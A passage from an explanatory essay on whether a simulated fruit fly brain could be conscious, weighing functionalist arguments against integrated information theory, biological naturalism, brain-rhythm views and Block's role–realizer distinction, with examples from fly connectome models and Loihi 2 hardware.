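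Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes an alternative to experience fading or suddenly disappearing. He supposes that conscious experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it still counts as *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze, though it is certainly not a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, but he definitely does not have a fainter one, so he never mistakes a faint experience for a vivid one.

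This reply assumes that experience has borderline cases and that it depends on an integrated pattern across the brain. Both assumptions are controversial. Mogensen supports the first by arguing that evolution's small steps make a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe. Anyone who thinks flies might be near the transition between the two has an additional reason to take the reply seriously.

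Mogensen also notes that Chalmers's principle leaves open whether a silicon device could do everything a neuron does. A chip in a fly would have to respond to hormones, release neuropeptides and change with experience. If only living cells can do all this, the principle might still be true, but no silicon fly would meet its conditions. The argument does not cover a chip that does most, but not all, of what a neuron does.

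How closely the chip must match the neuron is less clear for a fly than for a person. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine behaviour, which is a demanding standard for people because they can do and say so many things. For a simple animal, a description of groups of neurons might be enough. Chalmers's principle would then imply that a fairly coarse model has the animal's experience, even if its individual neurons were wrong. Keeping the neuron-level detail would still be the cautious choice.

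### Is a simulated fly like a simulated storm?

The philosopher John Searle objects to the idea of conscious programs by comparing them to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. He argues that a program can likewise represent everything that happens in a brain without producing a mind.

A program cannot reproduce wetness, because wetness requires water, but it can reproduce some other things. A phone that simulates the circuits of a pocket calculator really adds numbers, because adding only requires the right relation between the input and the result. Searle's storm example would count against a simulated fly only if experience were more like wetness than like addition, and neither example shows which it is.

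The storm example can also make it seem that a program contains only descriptions, but a functionalist can reply that the running computer has the fly's organization and doesn't just describe it. The computer is a physical machine. Its voltages cause other voltages to change, and these changes can follow the same pattern as the changes in a fly's brain.

### Implementing an organization and describing it

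Chalmers's definition of functional organization helps to separate the two. A functional organization specifies a set of parts, the possible states of each part, and how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and on the input. A physical system has this organization if it can be divided into parts whose states depend on each other in this way. The dependence must cover what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen.

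The antennal grooming circuit provides an example. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, one group of touch neurons could activate the neuron aBN1 only after the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons. The same intervention has different effects on other representations of the circuit:

| | What happens to aBN1 if someone silences the three neurons? | Does it implement the circuit's organization? |
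|---|---|---|
| A file listing the connections | Nothing, because the file has no activity | No |
| A recording of every neuron, played back | It stays silent, as in the recording | No |
| The running model | It fires | Yes, at the model's level of detail |

On a functionalist view, a recording of neural activity could match a real brain perfectly and still have the wrong organization, because changing one recorded neuron does not affect the others. A complete connectome stored on a hard drive also has no experience on this view, however accurate it is, because the simulated neurons affect one another only when a computer runs the equations.

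The table simplifies the case of the running model. In a fly, one neuron acts directly on the next, whereas in an ordinary computer a processor reads the number that represents one neuron, does a calculation and writes a new number for another. A commenter on the forum post *How to resist the fading qualia argument* points out that today's computers therefore do not really have the same causal structure as a brain, but does not consider this decisive.

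Chalmers addresses a similar case with another series of small changes, starting with a tiny person doing the work of each neuron. These people gradually take over each other's tasks and keep written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything. He argues that the system would still have experience if the marks on paper kept the same organization. The same steps could turn a fly with about 140,000 chips into a fly controlled by one processor and a large memory.

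This requires treating the stored numbers as the system's parts, even though they affect each other only through the processor. His definition seems to allow that. Someone who thinks the system needs separate physical parts that interact directly could accept that the fly with 140,000 chips has whatever experience the insect has, but deny that the same fly on a laptop does. The replacement argument alone supports the claim only for the chips.

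### Doing it "in the right way"

Klein and Barron are more cautious functionalists. They call their theory realizer functionalism, meaning that its claim about experience applies to *π*, the process that estimates the values of actions in living animals, and not to every process that could fill the same role.

Klein and Barron compare *π* with deep reinforcement learning, the method behind many programs that learn to play games. These programs also estimate the value of actions, but their signals mostly travel in one direction, whereas animal brains are full of loops. The programs also seem to need far more computation than an animal does. Klein and Barron do not think that solving the same problem is enough to make such a program conscious.

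They don't require living tissue either. They expect that the right description of *π* will almost certainly be in terms of information processing, so the theory is "not bound to biological systems". The description also has to be fairly abstract, because blind and sighted people are both conscious although their brains receive different information. They consider it an open empirical question whether any non-biological system carries out *π*, but they doubt that existing systems, or obvious extensions of them, do.

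A complete fly emulation would be a much better candidate than a game-playing program. If a fly carries out *π*, and *π* is a form of information processing, a program that preserves all of the fly's information processing should carry it out too. Klein and Barron do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from these two claims.

Their inability to specify *π* would also matter less for a complete emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator's builders need to understand the brain's parts but not how the whole produces a mind. If brain-wide rhythms turn out to be important, an accurate model of the neurons will produce them whether or not anyone planned for them. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently detailed copy would include *π* even if nobody could identify it. With an incomplete model, nobody could tell whether the missing details were part of *π*.

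### A route to artificial sentience

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Jonathan Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the "most obvious" route to sentient AI and gives OpenWorm as an example. The interviewer describes his 2024 book as suggesting that a synthetic worm brain, built neuron by neuron, might be closer to sentience than ChatGPT. Language models can discuss feelings in detail because they have learned from human writing, but an emulated worm, though silent, might copy more of what produces feelings in animals.

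According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, SelfAwarePatterns' summary of the book's chapters on AI, the issue became real for Birch when he learned that someone had loaded a version of OpenWorm's model into a Lego robot, which then moved in worm-like ways. The robot is poor evidence of sentience, since many different networks can produce lifelike movement in a machine. Birch is concerned about where such work could lead, and he regards whole-brain emulation as a source of risk.

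Jonathan Birch considers the worm *C. elegans* a priority for investigation, but not a "sentience candidate", his term for a system that we have some reason to think may be sentient. Copying a worm perfectly would therefore not make the copy a candidate, unless new evidence about worms changed his assessment.

The case for experience is stronger in insects than in worms. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he gives no theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct, but he thinks theories centred on the midbrain describe a realistic possibility. He says these theories lend some support to the idea that bees have experiences. An accurate fly emulation would therefore be a more serious candidate for sentience than an equally accurate worm emulation.

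Birch also worries that people might create sentient AI by accident, long before they realize it. This could easily happen with a fly emulation. Its builders would add neuromodulators, learning and bodily needs to predict feeding or navigation more accurately. They would judge each addition by whether the predictions improved, and couldn't learn from that whether the model had begun to feel something.

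## Could a perfect simulation still feel nothing because of its hardware?

A perfect simulation of a fly could feel nothing if experience depends on the machine as well as on the program. Integrated information theory implies that a simulation on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, and some biologically minded philosophers and neuroscientists think the same of a simulation on almost any computer. Both views contradict the third premise of the argument for experience in a simulated insect, that copying what the nervous system does is enough, but they are compatible with living insects having experience.

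### Unity as a physical property

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory (IIT), starts from features of experience, such as its unity. Someone looking at a red square sees its colour and shape together, as one thing. According to IIT, the physical system behind an experience must be unified too, with parts that constrain one another so that cutting the system in two anywhere would change how it works.

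Two tiny systems show what this means. In the first, units A and B are each either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, B will certainly be on next. If we cut the link from A to B and feed B random noise instead, B has only a 50% chance of being on, so the cut loses one bit of information. Cutting the link from B to A also loses one bit. In the second system, B copies A, but A gets its state from outside. B has no influence on A, so a cut in that direction loses no information.

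IIT measures how unified a system is by finding the cut that damages it least. The result, written φ, is above zero for the loop and zero for the chain. The full calculation includes causes as well as effects. For the same reason, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) rules out consciousness in any network whose signals travel only forwards.

When possible systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ has an experience. The character of that experience depends on the structure formed by the ways the system's parts, and groups of parts, constrain one another. The total amount of this structure, Φ, is the theory's measure of how much consciousness there is.

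Nobody has calculated φ for a fly, which would require searching through every way to divide its neurons into two groups. Four units can be divided in seven ways, but for the 139,255 neurons in FlyWire, the number of ways has more than 41,000 digits. The theory also requires a similar search for every smaller group of neurons. Still, a fly's brain has many loops, including the ring of compass neurons, so IIT probably implies that flies have some experience. It probably implies the same for worms, which Klein and Barron exclude.

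### A computer made of 117 gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a small system and to a computer simulating it. The small system, PQRS, has four logic gates that affect one another. The computer has 117 gates, including a clock and memory registers, and can simulate PQRS by running a stored program. The current version of *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes this example.

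The computer does everything PQRS does, but under IIT its φ as a whole is zero, while that of PQRS is positive. Some parts of the computer, such as the clock and the memory registers, also have a positive φ. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, put Φ at 391.25 for PQRS, in IIT's units, and at less than 6 for the computer's parts. Those parts would have the same structure if the computer were simulating something else. According to IIT, then, the computer copies the behaviour of PQRS but not the causal structure that would give PQRS its experience.

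Tononi and Christof Koch had already reached this conclusion about brain simulations in *Consciousness* (2014). They point out that simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. This resembles Searle's simulated storm, but IIT adds a reason based on the structure of the computer itself. Tononi and Koch suspect that a real computer would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, partly because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

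### A fly updated ten thousand times a second

The fly model by Shiu and colleagues can run in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At each step, the program does the following for every neuron:

1. It reads the neuron's voltage *v* and recent input *g* from memory.
2. It moves *v* by 1/200 of the distance to its current target, *v*<sub>0</sub> + *g*, and shrinks *g* by 1/50.
3. It checks whether *v* has reached the threshold. If so, it looks up the neuron's targets in a list and arranges for their values of *g* to change 18 steps later.
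4. It writes the new values back to memory.

Simulating one second takes 10,000 steps, and each step updates all 127,400 neurons, which makes about 1.3 billion updates. The computer uses the same few circuits to update one neuron after another, whereas a fly's neurons all work at the same time.

The connectome, like the simulated voltages, is data in the computer's memory, so loading the worm's connectome instead of the fly's would change the stored numbers but not the connections between the computer's gates. If the small example carries over to real processors, the laptop would have none of the fly's experience. Adding more realistic neurons, hunger or neuromodulators would not change that, because it would alter only the program and its data. But this conclusion extrapolates from a calculation for 117 gates to a machine with billions of transistors, whose φ nobody has calculated.

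### The fly brain on Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips are built more like a nervous system, with many small circuits that exchange spikes. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the model by Shiu and colleagues on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The chips have no shared memory. Each of the 1,440 cores used stores its own neurons and their incoming connections, and sends short messages to other cores when one of its neurons spikes.

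The researchers repeated the sugar experiment, stimulating about 20 taste neurons 150 times a second. Conventional software took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The chips took 0.054 seconds with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and 0.012 seconds with time steps of one millisecond. The advantage was smaller when more neurons were active. With every neuron firing 40 times a second, the chips took 5.8 seconds with 0.1-millisecond steps, compared with 14 seconds for the software.

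Firing rates mostly matched those in the original. Wang and colleagues traced the differences to two simplifications: they limited the strength of 1,091 very strong connections, and they delivered the sugar signal through *g* instead of changing the voltage directly.

Loihi 2 is closer than a laptop to what IIT requires, because different parts of the network run on different physical circuits. But about 96 neurons share the circuits of each core. Connections share hardware too, because the chips can use a single stored entry for several neurons that have the same effect on a target. This reduced the largest number of entries needed for one neuron from 10,356 to 165. In a fly, each of those 10,356 connections has its own synapses.

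Sharing circuits saves engineers space and money. In October 2026, *FPGAFly* reported fitting a fly connectome with 166,700 neurons onto a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Hardware designed to satisfy IIT would lose much of this efficiency.

Even a chip with a separate circuit for every neuron might not be enough. Each digital circuit would consist of many gates, with its own registers and a clock signal. Under IIT, consciousness exists at the level of detail where a system is most unified, and this might be the gates instead of the neuron-sized circuits. The chip would then contain many tiny systems and no fly-sized one. Spikes might also travel as messages through a shared network, which has a different causal structure from thousands of separate axons.

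None of this rules out consciousness in silicon in principle. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT implies that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. Analog circuits that continuously change one another's voltages might come closer to that structure than Loihi 2 does. *Only what exists can cause* leaves fully neuromorphic computers aside, so the result for the 117-gate computer does not settle the question for them.

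### Objections to integrated information theory

A functionalist can agree that experience is unified without accepting that the unity has to be in the hardware. Cutting a simulated network in two would disrupt its unity, just as cutting a real brain in two would. IIT does not count this unity because it holds between stored numbers rather than physical parts. To defend that choice, IIT's supporters have to explain why the theory's axioms about experience require a particular structure in the hardware.

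The theory is also difficult to test. An engineer could convert a network with loops into one whose signals travel only forwards by building a new copy of every neuron for each time step. Doing this for one second of the model by Shiu and colleagues would take about 1.3 billion neurons. Given the same input, the two networks would produce the same movements, but under IIT only the one with loops could have experience. If someone did the same with a human brain, both versions would also give the same reports. Critics use this "unfolding argument" to conclude that no experiment based on behaviour or reports could support IIT's claim about loops.

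IIT's supporters do not think such comparisons between artificial systems will decide the matter. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) predicts that it will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. This is a reasonable way to judge the theory, but applying the result to computers would still require a large inference, because they differ from human brains in many ways at once.

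IIT also implies that some machines are highly conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that it assigns a high Φ to simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence in a reply on Aaronson's blog, subtitled "the conscious grid" (cited in *Falsification and consciousness*, 2020). Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that the theory allows machines with arbitrarily high levels of consciousness. Under IIT, an engineer could therefore give a simulated fly's computer more experience by adding a large grid of gates, though that experience would have nothing to do with the fly.

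Under IIT, inactive parts matter as well, according to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Suppose a group of neurons in a fly's brain stays silent for a second. If a researcher had disabled them beforehand, all the activity during that second could have been the same, yet IIT implies that the fly's experience might have been different. Supporters accept this because the theory is about what a system's parts could do to one another as well as what they are doing.

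These objections make it hard to be confident that a simulated fly feels nothing on the basis of IIT alone. But other theories can raise the same worry about hardware. Chandaria and colleagues point out that global workspace theory, for example, can be read as requiring either a way of sharing information that any suitable computer can carry out, or physical parts with the right causal structure. On the second reading, someone could accept that flies have a workspace and still doubt that a laptop simulating a fly has one.

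### Does experience require a body that can die?

Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties that matter in IIT as neither computational nor distinctively biological. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness instead depends on our nature as living organisms. Living cells constantly take in energy and use it to repair and replace their own parts, and they die if this stops. Seth connects feelings to how the brain keeps such a body alive. Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, includes the example that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too.

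Today's simulated flies have no metabolism. A programmer could give each model neuron an energy store that falls with every spike, refills when the fly eats, and silences the neuron if it runs out. This might improve the model's predictions, but it would not give the computer a metabolism. If the simulated fly starved, the memory chips would be undamaged, and the programmer could restore the fly by reloading a file.

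A functionalist would argue that if metabolism matters because it changes how neurons respond, an accurate simulation will include those changes. If it matters in some other way, that contribution doesn't affect the fly's behaviour or what people say about their feelings, so it would be hard to find evidence for it. Seth could answer that we know of experience only in living things. But every known case also involves a nervous system with a particular organization, so these cases alone can't show whether being alive is necessary.

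Another problem, which Kleiner raises in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might build them into a machine. Seth is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive", according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. A robot fly that had to find fuel and continually rebuild its own parts might qualify, even if a perfect simulation of it on a laptop did not.

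*Life as Plasmas* (2026) combines this idea with IIT, arguing that a system can have the causal powers IIT requires only if something physical maintains them against decay. On this view, hardware with the right wiring would not be enough for consciousness unless it also had to sustain itself.

### Rhythms that spread through the brain

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, focuses on the slower electrical rhythms that living brains produce in addition to the signals sent from cell to cell. These rhythms spread across large regions as charged particles move back and forth through cell membranes. They affect when neurons spike and are affected by the spikes in turn. He thinks they may help to organize and unify the brain's activity.

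Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues could tell from the attention rhythm in a fly's brain which object the fly was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit, the fly switched its attention to an object it would normally find less interesting, and the rhythms changed too. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that manipulating the rhythms themselves would be more convincing. Researchers have done something like this in people, who did better on memory tasks when a device on the scalp made a slow brain rhythm more synchronized.

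Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are mostly a by-product of other activity. Jellyfish-like animals also have simple rhythms, although they are probably not conscious. Godfrey-Smith replies that different rhythms accompany waking, sleep and attention in flies, bees and octopuses, as they do in humans. This makes the rhythms less likely to be a by-product, but it does not show that they produce experience.

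The model by Shiu and colleagues cannot represent the spread of an electric field, because its neurons are points that affect one another only through synapses. It also has no spontaneous activity for a stimulus to modify. A modeller could give the neurons positions and shapes, calculate the electric field around them at each step, and add the field's effect to each neuron's voltage. If the rhythms influence behaviour, this model should predict it better.

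Godfrey-Smith, however, thinks calculating a rhythm is different from having one. He thinks an artificial brain might need a new kind of hardware, with something like cell membranes, in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect the rhythms. A Loihi 2 chip does not work this way. It contains electric currents, but its designers made the spikes depend on digital rules rather than on fields spreading across the chip.

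He claims that brains do things that computers do not, however we program them. He does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in experience only because of their materials. A functionalist can reply that the simulated field affects the simulated neurons just as the real one does in a fly. The disagreement is therefore about how to describe what the computer is doing. It does the same thing as the fly's brain if we describe both in terms of voltages and spikes, but not if we describe them in terms of moving charges.

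### Role and realizer

The philosopher Ned Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than inputs, outputs and the relations between them. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking easily when struck. In a wine glass, the realizer is the structure of the glass, and other fragile things have different realizers.

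Computational functionalists think that experience depends only on the functional role of a system's states, which could be the same in a fly's brain and a computer. Block argues that they overlook the possibility that experience depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out this role in animals. One such mechanism might be the combination of electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them.

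If that mechanism is necessary, a simulated fly lacks it even if every model neuron behaves correctly. Simulating each ion and transmitter molecule would not help, because the simulation would still run on transistors. The silicon fly in Chalmers's replacement argument would also lack the mechanism, even though its neurons are separate physical parts. Hardware that used real ions and transmitters might succeed, but only if it included whatever part of the mechanism matters.

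Nobody knows which part that is. A functionalist can appeal to Chalmers's argument and ask why the chemistry should matter beyond its effects on signalling. Block can answer that we already accept such dependence elsewhere, since two fuels can both power a car but only one may produce a particular exhaust gas. The analogy shows that his view is coherent, but we can measure exhaust separately from the car's movement, and we have no comparable way to measure experience separately from what people and animals do.

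Klein and Barron also use the word "realizer", but they mean a kind of information processing, which a good enough program could carry out. For Block, a description of the realizer might have to include the material that does the processing.

### Why the fly and its copy could differ

On all four views, a living fly could have experience, but a copy of it running on an ordinary processor would not, or might not.

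| View | What a living fly has | What might give a machine experience |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Neurons that directly constrain one another in loops | Hardware with a similar causal structure |
| Seth's biological naturalism | A body and cells that keep themselves alive | Machines that are alive in a relevant sense |
| Godfrey-Smith on rhythms | Electrical rhythms related to sleep and attention | Hardware with real rhythms of a similar kind |
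| Block on realizers | Biological mechanisms it may share with other conscious animals | Hardware with the necessary mechanism, if one exists |

The biological views do not establish that flies are conscious. Plants also have a metabolism and jellyfish also have electrical rhythms, so Seth and Godfrey-Smith would need further evidence that a fly has everything experience requires. But such evidence could support consciousness in the fly and not in its simulation. In an illustrative calculation, Chandaria and colleagues give living flies a high score for consciousness, mainly because of evidence about their bodies and how they interact with their surroundings. A simulated fly's body and interactions would exist largely inside the computer, so its score would depend on whether simulated bodies and surroundings count.

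On these views, experience requires a real nervous system, but the surroundings can be simulated. The fly in Seelig and Jayaraman's experiment saw an artificial landmark on a screen, but it could still have had experience because a living brain was responding to the image. Eon's fly has a computer in place of a brain, so on these views a better virtual world would not give it experience.

Someone who accepts that flies have experience because the central complex does the same job as the human midbrain needs an additional reason to deny experience to a computer doing that job. Block describes a tension of this kind, in which giving more weight to computational roles favours AI, while giving more weight to biological mechanisms favours simple animals. The additional reason could be that experience requires biological mechanisms that flies and humans share, such as neurons, synapses and many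 of the same transmitters, but the comparison between the central complex and the midbrain does not itself support that requirement.
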